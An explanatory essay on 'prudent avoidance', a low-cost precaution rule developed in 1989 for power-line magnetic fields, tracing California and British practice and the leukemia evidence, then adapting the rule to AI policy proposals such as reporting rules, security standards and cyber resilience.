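# Prudent avoidance: low-cost precaution against uncertain risks, from power lines to AI

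## What prudent avoidance asks for, and how it began with power lines

Prudent avoidance is a rule for dealing with risks that may turn out not to exist. People who follow it look for every way to reduce exposure to a suspected hazard, then take only the steps that cost little. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the late 1980s to address power-frequency fields, the electric and magnetic fields around power lines, wiring and household appliances. Regulators in several countries later adopted versions of it.

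*Biological Effects of Power Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (Nair, Morgan and Florig, 1989) defined prudent avoidance for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. A House subcommittee had asked OTA to review the health effects of high-voltage lines. The cover names only Indira Nair, but the library record also lists M. Granger Morgan and H. Keith Florig. The three had already published parts of the argument in a March 1988 article with G. L. Hester in *Public Utilities Fortnightly*. *Risk Governance for Mobile Phones, Power Lines, and Other EMF Technologies* (Kheifets, Swanson and colleagues, 2010) dates the first American recommendation of prudent avoidance to 1989.

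### The evidence in 1989

Electric power alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 times a second in Europe. The charge on a wire produces an electric field, and its movement produces a magnetic field. Until the 1970s, few scientists expected either field to affect the body. Fields at these frequencies carry too little energy to break chemical bonds, as X-rays can, or to heat tissue much, as microwaves can. Cells also maintain electric fields across their membranes that are at least 100 times stronger than any that common exposures induce.

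In one set of laboratory experiments, researchers put one half of each freshly killed chick's brain in a weak low-frequency field and kept the other half out of it. Less calcium flowed out of the cells in the exposed half, though only at certain frequencies and field strengths. Other laboratories reported changes in DNA synthesis and in how cells responded to hormones, and lower levels of the hormone melatonin in animals. Few of the cell experiments had been successfully repeated in a second laboratory. Nobody knew what they meant for a whole animal either, since the body may compensate for a small disturbance in its cells.

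The cancer studies began in Denver in 1979. Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper compared 344 children who had died of cancer with 344 others, and classified their homes by the type of electrical wiring outside and how close it was. Cancer was 1.6 to 2.2 times as common among children in the homes with high-current wiring. About 10 in 100,000 children develop leukemia each year, so a doubling would mean about 20. Studies in Rhode Island and Yorkshire found no such link, while one in Stockholm did. David Savitz's team studied Denver again with better methods, including measurements inside the houses. They found about 30% more childhood cancer overall, and roughly twice as much leukemia, in the homes with the strongest magnetic fields. Cancer overall was no more common in homes in the two middle bands of field strength.

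Nair and colleagues concluded that the evidence no longer allowed anyone to rule out a risk, but gave no basis for asserting a significant one. Later research has not settled the matter. In *High Voltage Power Lines in the United States*, a recent, undated draft brochure from Carnegie Mellon University, Morgan writes that "we are still not sure" and adds that any risk is much smaller than those of daily life.

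### Why risk analysis and "safe" limits failed

A conventional risk analysis estimates the dose people receive and how much illness it causes, then compares that illness with the cost of preventing it. For a chemical, the dose is roughly the amount that gets into the body, but no one knew how to define a dose of power-frequency fields. The relevant measure might be the strength of the field, its change over time, or the currents it induces in the body. Some experiments showed effects only within narrow "windows" of frequency and intensity. Others showed them only after several weeks of exposure, or only for a short time after the exposure changed.

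The choice of measure changed which sources looked worst. Nair and colleagues compared eight everyday situations, including standing under a 500-kilovolt line and sleeping under an electric blanket, on six measures of exposure. Standing under the line ranked high for intensity but low for duration, and few people ever stand there. Without a definition of dose, there was no way to tell from the rankings which source most deserved attention.

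The Carnegie Mellon group had tried to work around the gap in 1983. They built a series of models, each assuming a different plausible link between exposure and illness, and ran each across a range of values. The models produced so many possible outcomes that the results were useless for policy. Upper bounds on the harm were also too loose to guide a decision.

When regulators lack full knowledge of an agent, they usually assume that if some of it is bad, more is worse. They can then set a limit and tighten it as evidence comes in. The window effects undercut that assumption. If a field is harmful only at intermediate strengths, a rule that weakens a strong field could move people into the harmful range. The paper says only that limits could "arguably" do more harm than good in some circumstances, and the evidence available in 1989 does not support a stronger claim.

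Even so, by 1989 seven states limited the electric field on the right-of-way, the cleared strip under and beside a transmission line, or at its edge. Edge limits ranged from 1 kilovolt per meter in residential parts of Montana to 3 in New Jersey. Nair and colleagues suspected that regulators had chosen some of these limits for convenience. The risk of electric shocks already ruled out fields much above 10 kilovolts per meter, and fields much below 1 were common elsewhere, so a regulator could set a standard by picking a number in between. Many utilities had come to favor limits because they could tell opponents that they met the standard and go ahead with building.

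The authors objected mainly to the word "safe". A limit that officials present as a safety standard gives residents a false sense of protection, since no study shows that risk drops off below it. It also draws attention to the tall towers, when street-level distribution lines, house wiring and appliances might cause most of any harm.

### Five options for regulators

Nair and colleagues set out five courses of action. The simplest was to do nothing until the science improved. They judged that most informed people had preferred this a few years earlier, but that suggestive findings and public worry were reducing support for it. Another was only to inform the public. They wanted more good neutral information, because it was scarce and people seemed to have little confidence in the utilities' brochures. But they thought most specialists would by then have found information alone insufficient.

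A regulator could also adopt a field limit for transmission lines and ignore every other source. The authors wrote that this option rested on a "fiction" that science supported the numbers. A subtler option was to make people's exposure to transmission lines similar to what they already receive from streets, wiring and appliances. One argument for this is that society already accepts those everyday exposures. Another is fairness, because people beside the line would bear no unusual risk. New York had followed this logic by matching the fields of new lines to those of its existing 345-kilovolt lines, although lawsuits cast doubt on whether the public accepted even those.

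The remaining option was prudent avoidance. "Avoidance" means keeping people out of fields by rerouting lines and redesigning electrical systems and appliances, and "prudence" means "undertaking only those avoidance activities which carry modest costs". The search for such measures covers fields from every source. Keeping people out of a field requires no theory of which property of the field causes any harm, because it prevents exposure to all of them. Measures that only weaken a field, such as a new wiring layout, lack this advantage.

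The paper explains prudence with an example about diet. Fiber may help prevent some cancers and char-grilled meat may promote them, so many people eat more fiber and less char-grilled meat, even though the evidence is uncertain. But someone spending a week at a ski resort that serves only regular bread does not rent a helicopter to fly in high-fiber loaves. That would be foolishly expensive at best, and at worst a sign of paranoia. The skier believes the same thing about fiber as at home, but acting on that belief would cost far more at the resort.

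### How much is prudent to spend

Applying a rule based on modest cost requires some idea of how much is too much. Nair and colleagues measured the cost of a precaution per "person-exposure avoided", meaning one person kept out of the field, and set a ceiling by comparing it with what society already spends to prevent deaths from known hazards. Keeping one person out of a field that may be harmless cannot be worth more than preventing one certain death, so a person-exposure avoided should never cost more than society pays per death avoided.

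The reasoning is easier to check in symbols. Let *V* be what society pays to avoid one death from a known risk. Let *p* be the probability that the fields cause fatal illness at all, and *r* the chance that an exposed person dies of it if they do. Then:

value of one person-exposure avoided = *p* × *r* × *V*

Neither *p* nor *r* can be greater than 1, so the product can never exceed *V*, whatever researchers find. In its draft *Precautionary Framework for Public Health Protection*, the World Health Organization (2003) similarly suggested scaling the benefit of a measure against an uncertain risk by the likelihood that the exposure causes disease.

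That ceiling is far too high to be useful, because most exposed people would stay healthy even if the fields were dangerous. The authors concluded that spending up to "some thousands of dollars" per person-exposure avoided might be justifiable, and that significantly more would not be. They had worked out the bound in 1987, in briefing papers for Florida's environmental regulator. An invented calculation, not theirs, shows how a figure of that size can arise. Suppose the fields double a child's risk of leukemia, adding 10 cases per 100,000 children each year. Over 15 years of childhood that makes 150 cases per 100,000, so if every case is fatal, *r* is 0.0015. If society pays $2 million to avoid a death, keeping one child out of the field is worth $3,000 when the danger is certainly real, and $300 when there is a one-in-ten chance that it is real.

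The first step is better supported than the second. The upper limit, the value of preventing one death, follows from arithmetic. Lowering it from millions of dollars to thousands requires a judgment about how likely and how large the harm is, which the group had been unable to determine in its own risk analysis. "Some thousands of dollars" is therefore a reasoned judgment, but it can still separate many cheap proposals from extravagant ones because their costs differ so widely.

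The limit allows many changes to new equipment. When planning a new line, a utility can route it away from houses or widen the right-of-way. Manufacturers can redesign appliances if the change adds little to the price. An electric blanket, for instance, could use paired heating wires whose fields largely cancel, or warm fluid instead of wires. Replacing a few old appliances, such as electric blankets, might also be worthwhile. Rebuilding existing lines would usually exceed the limit, and so would throwing away every old appliance before it wears out.

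In 1985 a Texas county court ordered Houston Lighting and Power to pay $25 million in punitive damages for building a 345-kilovolt line within 60 meters of a school, although the line complied with state law. An appeals court later threw out the award, but in the meantime the company could not use the line and rerouted it around the school property for $8.6 million. At $3,000 a person, the rerouting would have been prudent only if it took nearly 2,900 people out of the field.

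Ordinary citizens also treated new and old equipment differently, but with less regard for cost. In *Preferences for Exposure Control of Power-Frequency Fields among Lay Opinion Leaders*, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) asked 199 adults around Pittsburgh, many of them parents from a hockey club, about 40 possible controls. About 64% wanted wider rights-of-way for all new transmission lines, but only 22% wanted them for existing lines as well. Yet 58% also wanted to ban new overhead transmission lines and put them underground, which is usually expensive. Asking some respondents to estimate the costs first made no significant difference to their preferences. The sample was well educated and fewer than half of the questionnaires were returned, so the percentages are a poor guide to the views of the general public. However, they suggest that the spending limit would be the hard part of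 the rule to explain.

The authors also foresaw a legal obstacle. Suppose a company redesigns its electric blankets to remove the fields, purely as a precaution. Leukemia patients could then sue, citing the redesign as proof that the old blankets were dangerous. A company that fears such a suit has a reason not to make even a cheap change. The WHO draft addressed the same fear by proposing an explicit acknowledgment that taking a precaution does not admit liability for not acting sooner.

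### A fee for each nearby resident

For transmission lines, the Carnegie Mellon group proposed setting the spending limit through a fee. A regulator would charge the utility $*X* for each person living within a set distance of a new line. The utility would then save money by keeping the line away from people wherever that cost less than $*X* per person.

Suppose *X* is $2,000 and a detour around a cluster of houses costs $100,000. If 80 people live there, the fee for going straight past them is $160,000, so the utility takes the detour. If 30 people live there, the fee is $60,000, so the utility pays it. The regulator doesn't have to approve each bend in the route, and no one has to declare any field strength safe.

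The revenue from exposures that the utility chose not to avoid would fund research on the health effects of the fields. The money would not go to the residents, who might reasonably object. The scheme also depends, again, on an arbitrary number, the distance within which a resident counts. The authors expected it to be considerably wider than the right-of-way, but a utility could still save money by moving a line just beyond it. Field strength falls rapidly with distance, roughly with its square according to Carnegie Mellon University, so a generous distance would keep the loophole small. The fee would not reduce exposure from wiring or appliances.

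If a fee proved unacceptable, Nair and colleagues would accept administrative rules instead, even a field limit. They objected more to the claim of safety than to the limit itself, so their condition was that the regulator say explicitly that the limit did not mark a safe level.

### One new line under four rules

Prudent avoidance is one of several rules for acting under uncertainty, and an invented example shows how they differ. A planned power line would pass the homes of 200 people, and the spending limit is $3,000 a person. A $300,000 detour would take 150 of them out of the line's field, at $2,000 each. Burying the line along that stretch would cost $20 million, or $100,000 for each of the 200.

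| Rule | What it requires in general | What it requires of this line |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precautionary principle | Stop or restrict a possibly harmful activity until its proponents show that it is safe | No line until the utility shows that the fields are harmless |
| ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") | Keep reducing doses of an agent known to do harm until further reduction is unreasonable | The detour, then weaker fields at the remaining homes, until the next reduction costs too much for what it achieves |
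| Weak precautionary principle | Do not postpone cost-effective protection merely because certainty is lacking | No refusing the detour just because the science is unsettled; no set figure for spending |
| Prudent avoidance | Reduce exposure by every means that carries a modest cost, and by no others | The detour, and no burial |

The strong principle would probably have stopped the line for good, because a utility required in 1989 to prove the fields harmless still could not do so after decades of research. The principle also ignores what people lose without the electricity. It resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

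ALARA, a principle from radiation protection, looks more like prudent avoidance, since both weigh cost. The International Commission on Radiological Protection first urged "the lowest possible level" of exposure and moved by stages to doses "as low as reasonably achievable, taking into account economic and societal factors". According to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, the commission took this path when it had to allow for effects of low doses that were plausible but hard to quantify, and it used the word "prudent" in the 1950s. But high doses of radiation certainly harm people, and radiation experts have a dose to measure and reduce. An engineer applying ALARA to the new line would not know which property of the field to lower, or whether lowering it would help.

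Prudent avoidance is best understood as a form of weak precaution. Under both rules, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and whether to act depends on the cost. The WHO draft objected that the precautionary principle "lacks clear definition", but its own advice was close to the Carnegie Mellon rule. It advised that measures of minimal cost need less evidence than expensive ones, and that where evidence is weak, an agency may reasonably analyze only very low-cost options.

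The weak principle is looser than prudent avoidance in two ways. First, it only rules out one bad reason for delay, whereas prudent avoidance calls for looking for cheap measures across every source of exposure. Second, it sets no spending limit. "Cost-effective" protection against a grave threat may be very expensive, and under the WHO draft a society may pay more than the expected benefit as insurance against a small risk of a serious consequence. Prudent avoidance allows only modest costs, and its spending limit counts harm one person at a time, so the worst harm it counts from an exposure is the death of the person exposed.

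## How regulators applied it to power lines, and what it achieved

California has applied a version of prudent avoidance since 1993. Its regulator capped spending on precautions at a share of each project's budget, whereas the Carnegie Mellon researchers had calculated the cost of precautions per person kept out of a power line's field.

### California's 4% benchmark

In January 1991 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, opened an investigation into magnetic fields. It asked a committee of 17 stakeholders what to do until the science was clearer. In March 1992 the committee recommended letting utilities reduce the fields wherever this would cost little or nothing. The Commission adopted this policy in November 1993, in Decision 93-11-013.

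The California Public Utilities Commission required utilities to take every measure that cost nothing, and to take low-cost measures to the extent that it approved them for a given project. It defined "low-cost" as in the range of 4% of total project cost, but specified that this was not an absolute cap. Each measure had to reduce the field noticeably, though the Commission set no target for the reduction. It set no exposure limit either, because it saw no firm scientific basis for any number. Electricity customers also paid for a research and education program, which the California Public Utilities Commission (1996) put at $5.6 million.

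In 1994, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility in northern California, wrote design guidelines to carry out the policy. The California Public Utilities Commission summarized them in a 2004 draft decision. Low-cost measures had to weaken the magnetic field by about 15% or more at the edge of the right-of-way, a threshold that the 1993 decision did not contain. PG&E ranked places by how much it thought the public worried about them. Schools and licensed day care came first, then homes, then commercial and industrial sites, and uninhabited government forest came last. PG&E would not pay for low-cost measures at one school unless it could do something comparable at every school on the route. This treated the schools equally, but it could block a cheap improvement at one school because a comparable one was difficult at another.

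Most of the measures were ordinary engineering. For its Tehachapi-Vincent project, Southern California Edison planned to arrange the wires of new lines so that their magnetic fields partly canceled those of neighboring lines. It also planned to make some poles 5 feet taller, widen a right-of-way by 180 feet and route part of a line away from future housing. The Commission ordered the company to build the project this way, according to *EMF Issues*, a chapter of the Commission's decision.

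A benchmark set as a percentage of the budget does not depend on how many people a precaution helps. For a hypothetical $100 million line, the benchmark allows $4 million. If spending that much keeps 1,000 people out of the field, the precaution costs $4,000 per person, which is within the "some thousands of dollars" that Nair and colleagues thought justifiable in 1989. If it keeps out only 50 people, it costs $80,000 per person, which is more than they thought justifiable but still within California's benchmark. The benchmark can also rule out precautions that are good value. Spending $10 million to keep 5,000 people out of the field would cost only $2,000 per person, but it would be 10% of the budget.

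A residents' group, 280 Corridor Concerned Citizens, later argued similarly that utilities should spend more than 4% where this would reduce fields substantially, particularly for large numbers of people. The Commission rejected the proposal but allowed exceptions in unique circumstances, according to its *Opinion Granting Intervenor Compensation to 280 Corridor Concerned Citizens* (2006).

### The 2006 review

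In 2002 California's health department published its review of the science. The work took eight years and cost more than $7 million, according to *EMF Decision Time in California* (2004), by Microwave News, a newsletter on radiation. All three scientists on the panel believed that the fields can increase the risk of childhood leukemia, adult brain cancer, Lou Gehrig's disease and miscarriage to some degree. They strongly believed that the fields do not increase the risk of birth defects.

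One commissioner summarized these findings in a draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2004), which called for a review of the policy. The draft noted that the Commission had "yet to examine the effects" of the policy, then more than ten years old, and proposed to find out how much it had reduced people's exposure.

The California Public Utilities Commission completed a review in January 2006 without answering that question. According to its decision, it judged the policy's results from the utilities' design guidelines and the parties' comments. It held no evidentiary hearings, refused to require measurements of the fields, and left out street-level distribution lines.

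In its *Opinion on Commission Policies Addressing Electromagnetic Fields Emanating from Regulated Utility Facilities* (Decision 06-01-042, 2006), the Commission kept the 4% benchmark. It was still "unable to determine" whether the fields harm health, and it promised to reconsider if new studies showed that they do. It preferred the name "low-cost/no-cost" to "prudent avoidance" as a clearer description of its purpose. The decision also made the 15% reduction a statewide guideline for low-cost measures. Utilities would have to list each measure they considered in a *Standard Table of Reduction Measures*, with its estimated cost and the reasons for adopting or rejecting it.

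California still makes precautions part of planning. Under *General Order No. 131-E* (2025), a utility that applies to build a transmission line must describe any steps it has taken or proposed to reduce exposure, and must summarize them in its public notice. The 4% figure comes from the 1993 and 2006 decisions.

### Britain and the World Health Organization

By the mid-1990s, regulators in at least 11 American states had adopted practices for reducing exposure. *Power Line Fields and Public Health* (Hafemeister, 1996) quotes this count from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

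Britain approved specific measures instead of setting a budget. The government asked a stakeholder group, SAGE, to assess possible precautions. The most effective option for power lines was to ban new homes and schools near existing lines, and new lines near existing homes and schools. SAGE's cost-benefit analysis showed that this would be very expensive, mainly because of lost land and property value. For high-voltage lines, the government adopted only "optimum phasing", which arranges the wires of a double line so that their fields partly cancel. According to emfs.info, a website run by the British electricity industry, this is the only precaution in place for such lines. The precautions for house wiring and local distribution are mostly existing good practice.

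The same site reports that some Scandinavian countries have general precautionary policies and that parts of Australia sometimes practice prudent avoidance. Switzerland and Italy have gone further and set precautionary exposure limits.

In 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against lowering exposure limits to "some arbitrary level", which it thought would be expensive and might not protect anyone. It called precaution "reasonable and warranted" but said that it should cost very little, because the evidence was weak and any effect on public health would be limited. It recommended low-cost measures in new facilities and new equipment, including appliances. According to emfs.info, which reproduces the text, this advice replaced a draft precautionary framework that the WHO never adopted.

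### The leukemia evidence since 2000

Few children live in strong magnetic fields, so researchers have combined studies to get enough cases. In 2000 Ahlbom and colleagues pooled nine studies and compared children whose homes averaged at least 0.4 microtesla (4 milligauss, the unit American regulators use) with children whose homes averaged less than 0.1 microtesla. Maslanyj, Lightfoot and colleagues (2010) report the results in *A precautionary public health protection strategy for the possible risk of childhood leukaemia*. In the high-field homes, 47 children had leukemia, where 26 were expected. The odds of leukemia were twice as high as in the low-field homes (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13). One American study supplied 17 of the 47 cases.

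Greenland and colleagues pooled twelve studies in the same year and found a similar increase above 0.3 microtesla. In 2007 another group tested whether exposure at night, when children are most reliably at home, had a stronger link with leukemia. They found the same doubling, but the link was no stronger at night. A 2010 analysis of seven newer studies showed a slightly weaker association. In 2022 Amoon and colleagues pooled more recent studies and found no increase in leukemia even above 0.4 microtesla.

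Part of the original association probably came from differences in who agreed to take part. Poorer families are more likely to live in apartments with strong fields, and fewer of them volunteered as healthy comparisons, so the comparison group looked less exposed than it should have. In a German study, this bias may explain 66% of the association. Laboratory experiments have also found no consistent way for weak fields to cause cancer. Maslanyj and colleagues judged the evidence for a causal link relatively weak but could not rule one out.

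Even if the doubling is real, the risk to each child is small. A British child's chance of developing leukemia before age 15 would rise from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 750. More than 70% of children with the disease survive for over ten years, so the added risk of death would be about 1 in 5,000. If society pays $2 million to avoid a death, keeping one child out of a strong field would be worth about $400, even if the danger were certain. This rough calculation leaves out the suffering and expense of an illness that the child survives, but it suggests that "some thousands of dollars" per person was a generous limit.

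The national totals are small as well. Britain has about 500 cases of childhood leukemia a year, and the central estimates attribute up to 5 of them to magnetic fields from all sources. One study's estimate for high-voltage lines was as high as 25, but that figure depends on the assumption that the risk extends 600 meters from a line, well beyond the distance at which the line noticeably strengthens the field. These estimates would rise if weaker fields also cause some harm. A policy that covers only new lines could prevent only some of these cases, too few to show up in health statistics.

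### What the precautions bought

California's 15% guideline may prevent little of whatever harm exists. If harm begins at 4 milligauss, a 15% cut would protect only homes that would otherwise be exposed to between 4 and about 4.7 milligauss. PG&E calculated that its proposed Jefferson-Martin line, south of San Francisco, would expose some buildings to as much as 15.5 milligauss at a typical load. A 15% cut would leave about 13, still well above 4 milligauss. The 1989 authors had preferred keeping people out of the fields to weakening them.

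In that case the Commission asked for more, requiring PG&E to bury the line 11 feet deep in residential neighborhoods and near schools, Microwave News reported.

Most strong exposures may come from sources that California's policy does not cover. In Britain, low-voltage sources account for 57% of exposures above 0.4 microtesla, mostly because of stray currents in and around the home. Nair and colleagues had warned against neglecting such sources.

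The available cost figures are old and cover far more than official policies, so they don't show what utilities spent on prudent avoidance alone. In a 1992 article in *Science*, Florig, who co-wrote the 1989 paper, estimated that Americans were spending more than $1 billion a year because of the fields. D. A. Bromley, a former White House science adviser, put the total before 1993 at more than $23 billion. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since public concern about cancer dated only from 1979.

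The GAO estimated that arranging the wires in a triangle would cost $90,000 a mile and reduce the magnetic field by 45%, while burying a line in steel pipe would cost $2 million a mile and reduce the field by 99%. Burial therefore costs about ten times as much per percentage point of reduction. Reducing average exposure from all American power lines to below 2 milligauss would cost $250 billion.

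How much to spend on precautions depends partly on values. A policy analysis for California's research program found that a wide range of spending could be justified, depending on whether officials compared total costs with total benefits or gave priority to social justice. British experts favored cheap measures. Maslanyj and colleagues added that money for precautions might do more good if spent on better treatment for children who do not respond to current drugs.

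### The physicists' objection

Many physicists thought even cheap precautions were a mistake. Hafemeister calculated that a magnetic field of 2 milligauss produces an electric field of about 4 millionths of a volt per meter in the body. The random motion of molecules produces fields about 5,000 times stronger in and around cells. If those fields do no harm, it is hard to see how a much weaker one could.

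He also argued that prudent avoidance has no natural stopping point. Once a regulator accepts that a field might be dangerous, frightened residents can use the threat of lawsuits to demand more precautions, and utilities have little reason to resist if customers pay. He called the result "regulation by fear". His examples included a town that buried several blocks of distribution lines at a cost of $20,000 per exposed person.

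The spending limit answers part of this objection. Twenty thousand dollars a person is well above what the 1989 authors thought justifiable, and Hafemeister took the example from Florig's article, which was about containing costs. Florig also described an office complex that planned for the fields at a cost of $100 to $200 per worker, which would fall within the limit. The physics makes it less likely that the fields are harmful, and so reduces the amount worth spending, but it is not an argument against arranging wires better at no cost.

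Hafemeister's political point is harder to answer, because a spending limit works only if regulators enforce it. Towns, companies and utilities spent much of the money he described on their own initiative.

### Public worry and lawsuits

Precautions can alarm the people they are meant to reassure. After an expert group reported on mobile phones, the British health department issued precautionary advice about their use. According to Maslanyj and colleagues, several studies suggested that such advice made people more worried. Britain's Health Protection Agency had the same concern about people living near existing power lines, who could do little to reduce their exposure.

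These findings apply more to public warnings than to engineering changes that few residents notice. But in California, the policy did not end the worry. The commissioner who drafted the 2004 order wrote that public concern "continues unabated", with hundreds of people objecting to recent projects. Each new line brought the same dispute, which added expense and could cause delay. Without a comparable state that took no precautions, there is no way to tell whether the policy made people more or less worried.

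Nair and colleagues had feared that companies would avoid precautions that lawyers could cite as proof of harm. But some utilities responded to the threat of lawsuits by spending more. Hawaiian Electric Industries spent nearly $5 million to reroute and rearrange lines, which a trade newsletter quoted by Hafemeister described as an example of the costly steps utilities took to avoid being sued.

In 1996 the California Supreme Court gave utilities some protection in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Covalt*, in which residents sought damages for the effect on their property of fields from an existing line. The court ruled that state law barred such a claim because it would interfere with the policy on the fields that the California Public Utilities Commission was still developing. The ruling concerned who had authority over the fields, so it did not settle whether a precaution can serve as evidence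 of harm. It also did not protect the makers of electric blankets and other appliances, which the Commission does not regulate. In two later cases, from 2002 and 2003, the court held that the same law does not block every lawsuit against a utility, as the Commission noted in the 2004 draft.

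## Choosing low-cost precautions against uncertain AI risks

The term "prudent avoidance" does not appear to have spread from power lines to AI. Searches of the web and research papers in December 2026 found no AI policy or paper that uses it. Writers on AI usually debate the precautionary principle instead, often in strict versions. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the principle as requiring strict regulation of a new technology's release. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether the principle in international law obliges governments to regulate AI that might threaten humanity, and what part cost-benefit analysis should play in the answer.

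Several recent proposals come closer to the Carnegie Mellon rule without using its name. They favor measures that burden AI companies or users very little and make sense while the size of the danger is unknown.

### A procedure for AI

The steps below adapt prudent avoidance to AI. They are an illustration and do not come from Nair and colleagues or any of the AI proposals.

1. Name the uncertain harm. "AI risk" is too broad to price, but "criminals use an AI model to break into hospital computers" is narrow enough.
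2. Choose what stands in for exposure. For a power line, it is the number of people in the field. For AI, it could be the number of people a system affects, the number of computer systems a model can reach, or the number of models that might themselves suffer harm.
3. List every way to reduce that exposure, including steps that people outside the AI companies could take.
4. Price each step, counting delay and lost benefits as well as money, and divide by the number of exposures it avoids.
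5. Set a spending limit, either per exposure or as a share of a budget, as in California's 4% benchmark.
6. Fix a date or a finding that triggers a review. California took until 2006 to review a policy it had adopted in 1993, which would be far too slow for AI.

Choosing a stand-in for exposure takes judgment, for much the same reason that no one could define a "dose" of power-frequency fields in 1989. Setting the spending limit is even harder. In an October 2025 report relevant to that limit, RAND, a policy research organization, explored what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

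An invented case shows how a test of that kind can work. Suppose that security testing costs $50,000 per hospital, and that a successful attack costs a hospital $10 million. Let *C* be the cost of the testing, *H* the loss from an attack, and *q* the amount by which testing lowers the probability of an attack succeeding. The testing pays for itself if:

*q* ≥ *C* / *H*

Here *q* must be at least 0.5 percentage points. An official who cannot estimate the chance of an attack may still be confident that testing lowers it by more than that.

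The test becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. If a $50 million program might prevent a $10 trillion disaster, it needs to lower the disaster's probability by only 1 in 200,000 to pass. No one can measure a change that small, so almost any program could pass.

### Building information and capacity

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also assume that no one can foresee what form the change will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that learning to do so takes years. They therefore advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build "optionality", the ability to act well later.

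Most of their measures would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send the more sensitive details to a government agency, and independent auditors would later check both the policies and whether companies follow them. Employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection even when no one has broken a law. Governments would also test models themselves, share the results with allies and hire more experts. According to Bullock (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

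The clearest estimate of a precaution's burden concerns a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock put the total burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies. That estimate leaves out the companies' work in preparing the reports and the agency's work in reading them, but the companies did not object to the basic idea when the government asked for comments. For whistleblower protection, the main drawback the essay identifies is a slight increase in frivolous lawsuits by former employees.

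Winter and Bullock would limit only the burden on companies. They think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". In their view, even a measure with a 95% chance of being a waste would justify its cost a thousand times over. That would require the benefit in the other 5% of cases to be 20,000 times the cost. A small office that tests models might meet that standard, but governments have limited money and would still have to choose between measures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, but even that is a finite amount. Under prudent avoidance, public money counts as a cost like any other, and the spending limit is far lower.

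The proposal also does less than prudent avoidance to reduce exposure directly. A safety report helps officials learn about a dangerous model but does not keep anyone away from it. An exception is the advice on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can use the model without its developer's controls. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

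Information is most useful for the review step. A government could adopt conditional rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules in general, but admit that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Critics could also object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. The essay's answer is oversight by elected officials. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would also help, since it would limit the agency's freedom to decide when to use its powers.

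Review matters because a proxy for danger, such as training cost, can go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, so Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update such definitions.

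### Strengthening defenses outside the AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) recommend steps that would reduce exposure more directly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify restricting what companies may release. The two computer scientists prefer "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

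For cyberattacks, they recommend using AI to search for weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies. They would also extend bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) beyond technology companies' products. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (2025) proposed similar preparations for AI incidents, including regular exercises for government and industry and a set process for learning from each incident.

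Many of these measures would be useful even if AI added nothing to the danger. Rerouting a power line protects no one's health if the fields are harmless, but securing a hospital's computers makes it safer from attackers whether or not they use AI. Defenders also do not have to predict which AI model an attacker will use.

Unlike power-frequency fields, cyberattacks are known to do damage. Winter and Bullock point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. It is uncertain how much AI will add to the damage and whether it will help attackers more than defenders. But because cyberattacks already do damage, governments can justify spending more on defenses against them than on precautions against a harm that may not exist.

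Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate what their measures would cost. They say that resilience needs significant investment but would be far less burdensome than strict "nonproliferation", which means keeping dangerous AI abilities out of most people's hands. A program for every hospital in a country could cost a lot in total but little per hospital. A cost limit per exposure would allow such a program, but a limit set as a fixed share of a small budget might not.

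Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted more time would have to license models and restrict downloads, which would also take useful tools from people who had done nothing wrong. The policy would also depend on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. They accept, however, that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A short delay might therefore count as a modest precaution, provided that defenders used it.

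### Which measures experts thought feasible

Even a low-cost measure needs someone willing to adopt it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures that might give developers reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The study ran in three rounds in January and February 2025.

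The experts were not optimistic about most of the categories, and by the last round they were more skeptical that most were feasible. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

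These answers favor light measures, but they do not show that such measures are the cheapest way to reduce harm. The experts rated desirability and feasibility, and a measure can be easy to adopt because it requires little. The study was also small, and it predates the California and New York laws that require AI developers to publish their safety policies. Winter and Bullock disagree with the experts on audits. They expect well-designed requirements to impose only a small burden, and they note that some leading AI companies have asked for them.

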